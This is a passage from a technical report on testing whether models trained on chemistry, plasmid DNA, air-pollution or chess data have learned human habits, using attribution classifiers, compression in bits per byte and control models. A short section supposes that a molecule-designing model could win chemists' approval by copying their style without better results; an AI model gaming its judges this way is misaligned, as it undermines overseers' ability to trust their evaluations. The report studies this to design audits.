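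Human choices can also distort a model without teaching it anything about people. Jia and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a reaction would succeed, one set on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 random ones. On 110 new random reactions, the best human-trained classifier was right 69% of the time and the best randomly trained one 79%. Always predicting failure would have been right 63% of the time. The two classifiers disagreed on 23 reactions. The human-trained one predicted that all 23 would fail, but 16 succeeded. Its errors came from conditions that chemists had rarely tried, but nothing suggests that it could predict what a chemist would try next.

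### Recognising a chemist's molecules

In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) tested whether a classifier could identify who made a molecule from its structure. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements.) They used ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their measured effects, and selected 1,815 authors with more than 30 papers and more than 600 molecules each. The classifier received each molecule as 2,048 bits recording which small fragments the molecule contains. No core structure appeared in both the training and the test molecules.

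The classifier's first guess was one of the paper's authors 27% of the time, and its top five guesses included one 60% of the time. A dummy model based only on how common each author was scored 0.03% and 0.15%. The classifier's log loss, converted to bits, was 5.3, against 10.9 for the dummy. Much of what looks like an author's style may just be subject matter. The most recognisable author, whom the classifier ranked first for 75.5% of their held-out molecules, works on ring-shaped molecules that are rare elsewhere in the database.

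Blevins and Quigley then trained models to predict whether a molecule is active against a given protein. One model received only the protein's name and the classifier's probabilities for the 1,815 authors. Each score below is the chance that a model ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Information about the molecule | Score |
|---|---|
| Molecular weight | 0.517 |
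| Author probabilities | 0.652 |
| Molecular fragments | 0.656 |
| Author probabilities and fragments | 0.658 |

The last three scores are practically equal, since each varied by about 0.065 between different splits of the data. Blevins and Quigley conclude that a model can do well here by learning "the sociology of the dataset", meaning which laboratories pursue which targets.

That conclusion goes too far, because the author probabilities were computed from the molecule's structure. Simple decoders that Blevins and Quigley trained to recover the fragments from those probabilities typically scored around 0.9, so the author-only model still received a good deal of chemical information. A useful control would sort the molecules into 1,815 groups by structure, ignoring authors, and repeat the experiment. If the score stayed near 0.65, authorship would have added nothing.

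Giving the activity model the real authors' names instead of the probabilities would be even cleaner, since a name contains no fragments. Blevins and Quigley recommend such baselines, and also tests on authors who are not in the training data. A model that relied on recognising laboratories should do worse on new ones, though new laboratories also tend to study new chemistry.

### Who designed the plasmid?

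Genetic engineers do much of their work with plasmids, small DNA molecules found in bacteria. An engineer designing a plasmid for a particular job can choose among many parts and ways of joining them. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution*, an article on tracing engineered DNA, explains that training, habits and available resources influence these choices, which together form a "methodological signature". Researchers hope to use such signatures to trace the source of an accident or attack.

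Most of these experiments in tracing engineered DNA to the laboratory that designed it use plasmids from Addgene, a repository where laboratories deposit their designs. *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA* (Nielsen and Voigt, 2018) describes a neural network trained on 42,364 sequences from 2,230 laboratories. *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (Alley, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) uses 81,834 plasmids and a few facts about each, such as its growth temperature, and pools laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids, leaving 1,314 categories. *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment* (Wang, Kille and colleagues, 2021) matches stretches of DNA without a neural network. A public competition with 299 teams followed, and *Analysis of the first genetic engineering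 attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) reports the results.

| Method | Correct first guess | Correct laboratory in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues | 70.1% | 84.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 76% | 85% |
| Competition winner | 81.9% | 94.9% |
| Winning entries combined | 83.1% | 95.1% |

More recently, *PlasmidGPT* (2026) described a generative model that learned from 153,208 engineered plasmids. Its internal representations give state-of-the-art predictions of the laboratory.

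To see what their network used, Alley and colleagues masked ten DNA letters at a time and measured how its probabilities changed. For one plasmid, masking any of several restriction sites, the short sequences where an enzyme cuts DNA, lowered the probability of the correct laboratory. Masking a place where the designers had changed a gene's usual start signal from ATG to GTG lowered it by about 10 percentage points. Another plasmid consisted of very common parts, and the network gave about 25% each to its true laboratory and to one that does similar research. Alley and colleagues call these case studies anecdotal, but they fit Nielsen and Voigt's finding that a combination of individually common choices often identifies the designer.

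Copying may account for much of the accuracy, because laboratories reuse their own plasmids. Wang and colleagues' success shows that a program can do well by matching stretches of DNA. The third-placed competition team used counts of short DNA sequences, without a neural network, and needed only 0.66 hours of processor time. A program can group plasmids that share copied DNA just as it groups related bacteria, without learning anything about engineers.

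Alley and colleagues kept each group of plasmids with a known common origin entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, but depositors may not record every reuse. *Identifying widespread and recurrent variants of genetic parts* offers a further check. It groups plasmids by signs of shared authorship to find variants of a part that probably arose more than once rather than spreading by copying.

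A simple model from Alley and colleagues identified the right country for 75.8% of plasmids from 33 countries, not counting the United States. This doesn't show that the model learned national habits, because the training and test data shared laboratories. It could have recognised the laboratory and learned which country it was in. A test for national habits would have to hold out whole laboratories.

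### What a general DNA model would have to show

All these systems were trained on engineered plasmids, and most were also given the laboratories' names. Evo 2 is a general DNA model, so a tester can't assume that it has learned anything about designers. The tester also can't assume that it was trained only on natural DNA. Databases of natural sequences often contain mislabeled engineered DNA, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025).

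A model's ability to tell engineered DNA from natural DNA would not be enough to show that it has learned human habits. *Synsor*, a tool built to tell them apart, wrongly flagged only 16 of 517 stretches of DNA from natural yeast. But engineered DNA often joins pieces from distant species, and a model could assign the join a low probability just because it has learned what each species' DNA looks like.

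A better test would measure whether Evo 2's internal activity can be used to tell laboratories apart. Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) provide a template in *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, although they were looking for antibiotic-resistance genes. They froze Evo 2 and trained simple probes on its activity. They paired nearly every resistance gene with another stretch of DNA from the same genome that differed by at most 20% in length and 0.05 in its proportion of G and C. A linear probe ranked a resistance gene above a non-resistance one 88.8% of the time.

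To test for information about designers, a tester could pair plasmids from different laboratories that have the same function, host and backbone (the standard part into which engineers insert genes) and similar length and composition. A probe that identifies the laboratory from Evo 2's activity would need to outperform both a classifier based on counts of short sequences and a probe on an untrained copy of Evo 2. Even then, the tester would have supplied the laboratories' names to train the probe, so its success would show only that Evo 2's activity contains information about which laboratory a plasmid came from.

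Evo 2's own probabilities would provide more direct evidence, as in the following hypothetical test. The tester looks for two design choices that have no biological connection but that the same laboratories tend to make, such as a cutting site near the start of a gene and a particular spelling of the DNA near its end. Several three-letter spellings can code for the same amino acid, so the choice of spelling doesn't change the protein. Suppose the spelling occurs in 60% of plasmids with that cutting site and 20% of the others. A model that has learned the connection will assign the spelling three times the probability after the site than without it, a difference of log₂(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.6 bits. The two choices must occur together in plasmids that share no copied stretch containing both, because otherwise the model could have memorized that stretch. The tester should also check whether a supplier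 sells the two parts as a kit.

### Well-studied species

Protein models learn from databases that reflect what biologists chose to study. *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design* reports that these databases contain too many proteins from standard laboratory organisms, pathogens and families that are easy to test. The models can give proteins from some species systematically higher probabilities than equivalent proteins from others. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* attributes this to uneven training data. *Evaluating Pretrained Protein Language Model Embeddings as Proxies for Functional Similarity* reports that accounting for how species are related improves predictions of what a mutation does.

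But an uneven database isn't always evidence of human preference. *Approaching Optimal pH Enzyme Prediction with Large Language Models* notes that UniProt, a large protein database, has twice as many bacterial sequences as eukaryotic ones, but nature may simply contain more kinds of bacterial protein. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, found that models place viral proteins between well-modelled cellular proteins and random sequences. This position could be because the databases contain few viral proteins or because viral proteins are unusual. By contrast, Evo 2's developers left out some viruses on purpose, as described earlier.

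A fairer comparison, also a proposal, would use close relatives, such as the laboratory mouse and a rarely studied wild rodent. If a model consistently gives the mouse's version of a protein a higher probability, and the two versions work equally well, the difference is probably because biologists have studied mice more. The model would then have learned a consequence of what biologists chose to study, but it might be unable to predict which animal they will study next.

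### Weekends in the air

Like the weekend dip in electricity demand, a weekly cycle in air pollution comes from human activity. *A Machine Learning--Based Surrogate EKMA Framework for Diagnosing Urban Ozone Formation Regimes* (2026) reports that daytime ozone in Los Angeles is higher at weekends. This happens because emissions of nitrogen oxides, which destroy some of the ozone, are lower then. A model that had learned only that less traffic means cleaner air would wrongly predict lower ozone at weekends.

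Weekends in a short record may also be windier than weekdays by chance, so the tester has to hold the weather fixed. If the model takes a date as input, the tester can run it several times on identical weather and change only the date. Comparing a Sunday with the average of the Thursday before and the Wednesday after cancels a steady seasonal trend, because both weekdays are three days away. Suppose the model forecasts nitrogen dioxide levels of 40 for the Thursday, 33 for the Sunday and 42 for the Wednesday. The weekday average is 41, so the weekend effect is a drop of 8 units, or about 20%. The tester then repeats the analysis with invented weeks of six and eight days. If the invented weeks show dips of the same size, the weekend effect is probably noise.

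Many models receive no date but can infer the day of the week from other inputs. Traffic counts and electricity demand reveal the weekend, as do emission estimates that include a weekly schedule. Past pollution can reveal it too. If working days were always dirty and weekends always clean, any five consecutive days would identify the day of the week. Four wouldn't always be enough, because four dirty days could run from Monday to Thursday or from Tuesday to Friday, so the next day could be Friday or Saturday.

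*ChronoSteer* (2025) uses a language model to correct a numerical forecasting model. In one example, the numerical model had four days of data ending on a Friday and had to forecast Saturday. The language model had the date, and it called for a lower forecast of particulate pollution because people are less active on a non-working day. The knowledge about weekends came from the language model, so a tester who scored only the combined system could wrongly credit the numerical model with it.

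Holidays can show whether a model has learned more than a seven-day rhythm. A model that has learned only the weekly cycle will forecast a working day's pollution for a Wednesday holiday. *SOCAIRE* (2020), which describes a forecasting system for Madrid, reports that holidays and long weekends distort the weekly cycle so strongly that days were sorted by hand into six types, including the day before a holiday and the day after a long weekend. Accurate holiday forecasts from that system would therefore be little evidence of what it had learned on its own.

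Published studies include parts of the fixed-weather test. *Daily pollution forecast using optimal meteorological data at synoptic and local scales* (2014) compares forecasts for Lisbon with and without a weekly component, which it attributes mainly to traffic and business. The Los Angeles study trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, that explained about 86% of the variation in ozone in 2025, but its weekend comparison used average ozone levels without holding the weather fixed.

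A human rhythm can be plain in the data but missing from a model's forecasts, so negative results need caution. *Predictive Modelling of Solid Waste Generation through Time Series Analysis* (2026) tested four forecasting methods on a city that produces more waste on weekdays. Only the method with an explicit weekly term preserved that pattern. The other three forecast more waste at weekends, though the researchers had split the training data into weekdays and weekends, which may have made the cycle harder to learn.

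### From habits to people

Most of these habits are like the table of favourite numbers described earlier. A model can predict that a chemist will work at pH 8 without representing anything the chemist wants or believes, and the weekend dip in pollution would look the same if machines shut down automatically two days in seven. Jia and colleagues don't claim to know the psychology behind the popular amines. Chemists may find symmetrical molecules attractive or just remember them more easily. Both explanations predict the same skewed record, so the success of a model trained on that record isn't evidence that it understands chemists' motives, let alone that it could deceive chemists.

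A tester can still check whether a model has learned a general rule about chemists or only a list of their favourites. Suppose the first paper on a new family of crystals reports using pH 5, and the random experiments show that other values work just as well. The model should predict that later chemists will use pH 5 if it has learned that they copy the first successful recipe, but pH 8 if it has only memorised frequencies. This test is also hypothetical and would need papers published after the model's training.

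Even shallow knowledge of people could affect the audits that worried Kumar and Garrabrant, because a model can produce what its judges like without having a theory of them. Chemists reviewing a list of proposed drugs, for example, may prefer molecules that resemble their own. A tester could check for this by giving a molecule-designing model examples from one laboratory and then from another, using the same target protein and examples that are equally active against it. If the designs take on each laboratory's style without becoming more active, and each laboratory's chemists give higher ratings to designs in their own style, then the chemists' approval has become a less reliable sign that the molecules work.

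## Measuring how well a model compresses human text

Written text records far more of what people want, believe and do to each other than recipes or traffic fumes do, and a model can predict it without being able to read it. A tester can rewrite the text in the model's own alphabet, for example as nucleotides, and add up the surprisal (negative log probability) the model assigns to each symbol. The total is the size to which the model could compress the text. This size is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because spelling and grammar account for most of the text's predictability.

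### From probabilities to file sizes

A lossless compressor shortens a file so that a matching program can restore it exactly. Any model that gives probabilities for the next symbol can do this through arithmetic coding. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part for the actual first symbol, divides that part among the possible second symbols, and so on. Probable symbols shrink the interval only a little. At the end, the coder writes a binary fraction that identifies a stretch inside the remaining interval, and a decoder with the same model can retrace every step.

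The width of the last interval is *P*, the probability that the model gave to the whole text. The length of the code is

code length = ⌈−log₂ *P*⌉ + 1 bits

where the brackets mean rounding up. Since *P* is the product of the probabilities of all the symbols, −log₂ *P* is the sum of their log losses.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the string AIXI and a model with a three-letter alphabet. The model assigns A a probability of 0.45 as the first letter. After A, it assigns 0.2 to A, 0.6 to I and 0.2 to X, so I gets the middle 60% of A's interval.

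| Letters coded | Remaining interval |
|---|---|
| none | 0 to 1 |
| A | 0 to 0.45 |
| AI | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| AIXI | 0.322 to 0.341 |

The last interval is 0.019 wide, which corresponds to a total loss of 5.7 bits. Rounding up and adding 1 gives 7 bits, and the code is 0101010. An ordinary text file would use eight bits for each letter, or 32 bits in all.

For a long text, the rounding is negligible, so a tester can skip the coding and add up the losses. Dividing the total by the text's length in bytes gives a score in bits per byte, where 8 means no compression. A compressor can also be converted into a predictor. Delétang and colleagues do this with gzip, a common compression program, by checking how much longer its output becomes with each possible next symbol. A tester can therefore score neural networks and ordinary compressors on the same scale.

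### From text to images, and back

In the best-known result of this kind, Delétang and colleagues tested how well Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind language model trained mainly on text, could compress pieces of photographs and recorded speech. It compressed the images to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%, according to the paper's summary, or to 48.0% and 21.0%, according to its table of results. Either way, Chinchilla did better than PNG, a format designed for images (58.5%), and FLAC, a format designed for audio (30.3%).

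These percentages exclude the size of the model. With Chinchilla's weights included, the compressed images would take up about 140 times as much space as the originals. That matters for saving disk space, but a tester can leave out the weights' size because the aim is to learn what they contain.

Much smaller Transformers trained only on Wikipedia did terribly on other kinds of data. One with 3.2 million parameters compressed Wikipedia to 17.0% of its original size but expanded images to 215.8% of theirs. That is about 17 bits per byte, more than twice the 8 bits that uniform guessing would need, and it happens only when a model puts too much probability on the wrong bytes.

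For a DNA or chess model, the relevant transfer is the reverse, from non-text training to text. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained small Transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, photographs or recorded speech, or on mixtures of these. They then froze the networks and tested them on new data of each type, using a gigabyte of Reddit posts as the text. The best network compressed the posts to 21.7% of their original size, compared with 28.6% for LZMA2, the method behind 7-Zip, and 39.4% for gzip. But no network beat standard compressors on a type of data missing from its training.

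Adding non-text data to text didn't help much either. Networks trained on 33 gigabytes of text alone compressed text better than networks trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text and the same amount of images or audio. The audio was all speech, so even human material in another format may not help a network compress text.

If a model doesn't know English, a tester might try training it on some and seeing how well it learns. In *Beyond Language Models*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2024) did this with networks that read bytes. They trained the networks on different kinds of data, then trained them all on the same collection of news articles.

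| Earlier training | Bits per byte on news articles |
|---|---|
| None | 1.350 |
| Photographs | 1.418 |
| Recorded speech | 1.399 |
| Photographs and speech | 1.406 |
| Wikipedia | 1.064 |
| All three | 1.094 |

Photographs and speech made the networks slightly worse at news than having no earlier training at all.

Some artificial data helps models learn language. Cellular automata are grids of cells that change by fixed rules, and they contain nothing about people. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that training on them first improved perplexity on language by up to 6%, or about 0.09 bits per token, and made learning up to 1.6 times as fast. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), however, reports that a network progressively loses what it learned from such data once training on language begins, and that in an earlier experiment, starting with strings of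 nested brackets lowered the final loss by only about 0.6%. Still, if training on cellular automata can speed up the learning of English, then learning English quickly does not show that a model knows anything about people.

### Compression without human data

More recent experiments show that a network can compress human text without training on any human data. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, fed random characters through small networks with random weights and trained Transformers on the output. The Transformers then predicted Wikipedia, a German book and program code using substantially fewer than 8 bits per byte. They also beat a simple statistical model that learned from the same 512 bytes of context, and larger Transformers generally did better.

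Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, used two networks, one of which wrote short programs while the other learned to predict their output. Loss on web text fell steadily with more computing. By their fitted curve, each tenfold increase removed about a quarter of the loss that could still be removed. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish between patterns common to many kinds of data, such as copying and nesting, and "contingent information", which includes the facts and symbols of a particular dataset. Their networks could learn only the former in training. (The researchers did use loss on web text and human DNA to choose the training settings, so a little information about both got in.)

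The most striking result comes from Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*. Each of their training sequences came from a new artificial "language", a small set of randomly chosen equations that produced one byte at a time. No language appeared twice, so the network could do well only by working out each one from the beginning of the sequence. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network Wikipedia articles in six real languages. Its loss fell from 8 bits per byte at the start to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes, which is about 200,000 words of English. (Some of the differences between languages come from the encoding, since a Chinese or Hindi character takes three bytes.)

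This network had never been trained on any real language, so it must have learned what it needed from the test text. A tester who scored only the end of a long document could easily mistake such a network for one already trained on English. Evo 2 can also learn rules from its input, so the same mistake is possible with a DNA model.

Testers can separate what a model learned in training from what it learns during the test by using short passages, clearing its context between them, and plotting the loss at each position. A model that learned English in training should have a low loss within the first few words. If the model is learning from the passage, its loss will start near 8 bits, or higher if it favors other kinds of text, and fall over the passage.

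### Writing English in nucleotides

*How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) notes that Evo 2 treats every nucleotide as a separate token, so a tester fully controls how text reaches it. The following procedure was devised for this report and is not a published test of Evo 2.

A byte has 256 possible values, as does a string of four nucleotides. Let A stand for the bits 00, C for 01, G for 10 and T for 11. Then "Sally" becomes

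CCAT CGAC CGTA CGTA CTGC

The tester runs the model on the nucleotides, rescales its probabilities for A, C, G and T so that they add up to 1, and sums the losses. Blind guessing among the four nucleotides gives a loss of 2 bits per nucleotide, or 8 bits per byte, the same as blind guessing on the original text.

All five groups above begin with C. In the standard code for plain English text, the first bit of every byte is 0, so the first nucleotide of each group is always A or C. A model that learns this pattern needs 1 bit for that nucleotide instead of 2, which lowers the total from 8 bits per byte to 7, even if the model has learned nothing about people or English.

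A predictor can make more savings of this kind. Every letter of the English alphabet begins with C, while spaces, digits and common punctuation marks begin with A. If five characters in six are letters, the first nucleotide needs only 0.65 bits. In a text of only lower-case letters and spaces, a predictor that knows just which 27 symbols can occur needs log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits per byte. Cowsik and colleagues describe the same effect in reverse. Their DNA data used eight symbols, so a network could go from 8 bits to 3 just by recognising the alphabet.

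The choice of code can also worsen a model's score. With the code above, every lower-case letter from a to o begins with CG, a pair that is rare in human DNA. A model that predicts human DNA well might give English text a lower probability for that reason alone. There are 24 ways to assign the four pairs of bits to the four nucleotides, so the tester should repeat the test with several of them.

Other alphabets don't map exactly onto bytes. The 20 standard amino acids form 400 possible pairs, enough to encode all 256 byte values, but blind guessing takes 8.64 bits per byte instead of 8 because 144 pairs are never used. If a code discards information, the tester has to add the discarded bits to the compressed size. For example, the language models that Delétang and colleagues tested could accept only half of the possible byte values, so the researchers removed one bit from each byte of image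 or sound and added it to the compressed file unchanged.

### A ladder of baselines

A saving over blind guessing is only the first rung of a ladder. Each later baseline removes another explanation that has nothing to do with people:

1. Uniform guessing costs 8 bits per byte, and a model can beat it by noticing which symbols occur.
2. Letter frequencies cost about 5 bits per byte on Wikipedia, by Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's measurements. To beat them, a model has to use the order of the letters.
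3. A standard compressor also finds repeated words and phrases.
4. An untrained copy of the network shows how much comes from its design.
5. The same network trained on non-human data shows how much comes from a general ability to pick up patterns.

The baselines need to receive as much text at a time as the model does. The table shows Delétang and colleagues' results for a gigabyte of English Wikipedia, converted to bits per byte.

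| Predictor | In pieces of 2,048 bytes | Whole file |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.85 | 2.58 |
| LZMA2 | 4.00 | 1.84 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters | 1.36 | not tested |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 0.66 | not tested |

LZMA2 needs more than twice as many bits when it compresses the text in small pieces. A model that scored 3 bits per byte on short passages would beat LZMA2 on those passages, but would seem to lose if the tester compared it with LZMA2's figure for the whole file. The two neural networks also had an advantage, since the small Transformer had trained on the first tenth of this file and Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. A tester should use text that the model can't have trained on.

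Standard compressors should run on the original bytes, not on the nucleotides. In Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's tests on a bacterial genome, gzip needed 2.25 bits per letter. Blind guessing among four letters needs only 2 bits, so gzip run on nucleotides would be far too easy to beat.

Few testers can afford to train a second Evo 2 on computer-generated sequences for the last comparison. They could instead use a smaller network already trained without human data, but then a difference in score might come from the difference in size.

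Suppose a DNA model scores 6 bits per byte on new passages of lower-case English. That is 2 bits better than blind guessing, but worse than guessing evenly among the 27 symbols the passages use. If the model instead scored 2 bits from the first few words on, while a human-free network of the same design scored 7, its training data would almost certainly have included English.

Outsiders often can't check whether a model has learned from text, and they could use this test to find out. It is much less useful for judging whether the model understands people.

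### What the bits are made of

To predict a sentence, a model may need to know how to spell "marble", that "had not" usually comes before a participle, that marbles stay where people put them, and that Sally didn't see Anne move hers. Only the last is about minds, so a good score on text could come entirely from the others.

A rough calculation shows how little knowledge of people's beliefs contributes to the score. At 0.8 bits per byte, a 600-byte version of the Sally-Anne story compresses to 480 bits. Sally's false belief matters mainly at the point where the story reveals whether she looks in the basket or the box. A model that gives the basket a probability of 7/8 instead of 1/2 saves 0.81 bits there, less than 0.2% of the total. A model that is 1% better at everything else saves about 4.8 bits, nearly six times as much, so it would get a better score even if it knew nothing about beliefs.

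A bad score is just as ambiguous, because a model can know something about people without knowing the language of the text. Maia, the chess network trained on human games, can predict many of the mistakes that club players make, but it was not trained on any text. If a tester found a way to feed it English, it would presumably do very badly, as would a psychologist who reads only Japanese.

The tester therefore has to isolate the social part of the text or avoid text altogether, and the designs below try to do one or the other. Any part of a design not credited to a source was constructed for this report.

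### Matched passages and paired endings

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024), a set of test items for language models, supplies a useful template. It uses the same format for social and physical knowledge, and the same target sentence is plausible after one context and implausible after another. A tester could write a social item with these two contexts:

Ann wants to please Tom and annoy Sue.

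Ann wants to please Sue and annoy Tom.

The target sentence is "She bakes Tom his favourite cake." Its spelling and grammar are the same in both cases, so their contribution to the loss largely cancels out when the tester subtracts one loss from the other. The two contexts also contain the same words, so a simple association between "please" and "favourite" can't explain a difference. A matching physical item could describe an upright jar and an upside-down jug, or the reverse, followed by "Water pours out of the jug."

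If the wrong context adds 5 bits to the loss on physical items and only 0.2 bits on social ones, the model can connect English sentences, so something else must explain its weakness on the social items. If both differences are near zero, the model probably lacks basic English, and the test doesn't measure its social knowledge. The main limitation is that nobody can match the two kinds of item perfectly, so the physical ones might be easier or closer to sentences in the training data.

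Paired story endings test a single choice. The tester writes two versions of a story, one in which Sally is outside when the marble moves and one in which she is watching, and compares the losses for "basket" and "box" at the end of each. Suppose the losses are as follows.

| Sally was | "basket" | "box" |
|---|---|---|
| outside | 3 bits | 5 bits |
| watching | 4.5 bits | 3.5 bits |

The model prefers "basket" by 2 bits when Sally was outside and "box" by 1 bit when she was watching, so whether she saw the move shifts its preference by 3 bits. This comparison leaves out the rest of the story, which avoids the problem of detecting 0.81 bits among 480.

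This works only for a model that has learned English, which rules out most of these systems. It could work for a theorem prover built from a language model, because Lean files can include comments in ordinary English. A tester with access to the prover's probabilities could put the story in a comment and measure the probability of the last word. The stories need to be new, as in the earlier tests that use words.

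### Text from a grammar

A tester can also compare human text with sentences that a program has generated from a grammar. These sentences have plausible structure, but no person with goals wrote them. Unlike with human text, the tester knows the probabilities the program used, and so can calculate the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach.

Suppose this minimum is 2.5 bits per byte and the model scores 2.6, so it has learned nearly all of the grammar. The tester then runs both the model and the grammar on human text. If the grammar needs 2.4 bits per byte and the model needs 1.9, the model uses half a bit less per byte because it has knowledge that the grammar lacks.

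That half bit need not come from social knowledge, because sentences from a grammar also lack physical facts, topics that continue from one sentence to the next, and set phrases like "ladies and gentlemen". Comparing the two kinds of text can rule out grammar as the full explanation, but it can't separate psychology from everything else that makes human text coherent.

The grammar may not be free of human influence either. The grammars in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) take their rules from the Penn Treebank, a collection of real English sentences whose structure linguists have labelled. A network trained on text from such a grammar has learned something about how people write, so it isn't a human-free baseline. Grammatical structure also affects which kinds of data a network predicts well. In Cowsik and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on grammar-generated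 sequences predicted text and code better than the self-play networks did, but images, music and speech worse.

### Records without words

The remaining option is to use sequences other than English that people have produced. Music is an obvious candidate because it has a lot of structure and no words. Beating standard compressors on music isn't evidence of knowing about musicians, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's network did so without having trained on any music. It compressed recorded piano performances to 2.63 bits per byte, compared with 3.93 for gzip and 2.99 for PPMd, a stronger standard compressor. A tester would again need the human-free network as a baseline.

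A simpler record, such as coin flips that people make up, might be better. People who try to invent a random series tend to switch between heads and tails too often. If they switch 60% of the time, a model that expects this can encode their flips in an average of 0.97 bits each, while any model needs at least 1 bit each on average for a computer's random flips. The tester could write heads as one nucleotide and tails as another, and repeat this with every possible pair of nucleotides so that the model's preference for any one letter cancels out.

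The saving is only about 0.03 bits per flip, so the tester needs many people. Eight flips from each of 1,000 people give 7,000 chances to switch. The total saving is then about 200 bits, roughly eight times the standard error. Short series also give the model little chance to learn the habit during the test.

A DNA model might predict switches for an unrelated reason, such as a pattern in genomes, and match the human habit by luck. As with the agent that keeps right in a corridor, a single habit is weak evidence, so the tester would need several unrelated ones. Coin flips, like the table of favourite numbers, also have nothing to do with wants or beliefs.

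Records already in the model's format are best, because they require neither English nor an artificial code. The log-loss scores described earlier for chess programs come from compression tests of this kind.

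## Checking the tests on models whose knowledge is known

If a chess program matches human moves no better than a self-taught program does, it may have learned nothing about people, or the test may be too weak to detect what it has learned. Qwen3's failure to copy symbols in an unfamiliar encoding shows that weak tests are a problem. A tester can find out how weak a test is by running it on control models, which are known either to have or to lack the knowledge. If both kinds of control model score about the same, the test's result on a model whose knowledge is unknown means very little.

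### Leela, Maia and a closer match

Ideally, two control models would have the same inputs, outputs, size and training method, and only one would have learned from human data. Leela and Maia come close, but their remaining differences could affect the comparison.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that giving Maia the last 12 moves (six by each player) raised its accuracy by about 3 percentage points, in addition to the 5 to 10 points it gains by not searching. If Leela had neither advantage and would have gained as much from them, these advantages could explain Maia's whole 6.9-point lead in predicting the moves of players rated 1900. They can't easily explain the peak in each Maia model's accuracy, so the peak is better evidence than the lead.

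The training goals differ too. Nobody trained Leela to predict anyone's moves, so it might predict people badly for that reason alone.

A tester could remove these differences by training two copies of Maia's network to predict the next move in recorded games. One copy would learn from human games and the other from games between self-taught programs. Some of those programs would be weak, so that the two collections contain about the same number of blunders. This experiment is proposed here rather than taken from a published paper. It should take little compute, since Maia's network is small and a much larger one predicted moves only slightly better.

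Go already has a fairly close pair of networks. KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by self-play, has a separate network trained on human games. That network's file name includes "b18c384nbt", the name of an architecture that KataGo also uses for self-play networks, so it is probably similar in size to those networks. However, the training goals differ. The human-trained network's predictions also depend on the players' rank and the date of the game, as the announcement *KataGo v1.15.x* shows.

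### Why one pair is not enough

A worthless test will score an exposed model above an unexposed one half the time. With three of each, the chance that it scores every exposed model above every unexposed one is 1 in 20. With five of each, it is 1 in 252.

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) used 60 control models to check tests of whether a language model has forgotten something. They trained 30 on facts about fictitious authors, in formats such as biographies and questions, and 30 on similar material without those facts. For each test, they measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the test separates the two groups perfectly.

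The 12 tests scored between 0.71 and 0.95. The truth ratio, which compares the probabilities a model gives to true and false answers, scored highest. The probability of the correct answer alone scored 0.82. The truth ratio's advantage fits the earlier case for scoring matched pairs of endings. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) extended the check to 20 tests, again with 30 models of each kind, and *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) adapted it to models that also process images.

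### Planting a known amount

Control models trained with and without human data show whether a test works at all. A tester has to plant different amounts of human data in the models' training sets to find the smallest amount the test can detect.

The clearest published example uses text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models on the same corpus, but added texts to the training data of one model in each pair. They chose at random how often each text would appear, from never to 256 times. The table shows how well a model's loss separated planted texts from similar ones that the researchers had left out. The scores are AUCs for a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens.

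| Copies planted | Book passages | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Planted text was almost undetectable with one copy in the training data and obvious with 64. The smallest detectable number of copies also depended on the test. In a model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to detect it from the model's loss, but testing whether the model could reproduce it word for word required 16.

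The direction of a question also affected the results. Some of the planted texts were chats between users with assigned personalities. Given a username, the model was close to chance at picking the right personality from ten. Given the personality, it picked the right username up to 34% of the time for chats planted 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing. A tester who asked only for personalities would have missed this knowledge.

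These experiments planted particular texts, but social knowledge consists mostly of regularities that run through many records. A tester could use the two-copy chess design to measure how sensitive each test is to such regularities. Suppose each training set has 12 million games. The tester replaces none, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the self-taught programs' games with human ones, so a network at the 0.1% level sees 12,000 human games. The tester then trains several networks at each level and runs every test on all of them. A test's detection limit is the smallest share of human games at which it gives a positive result for, say, at least 80% of the networks.

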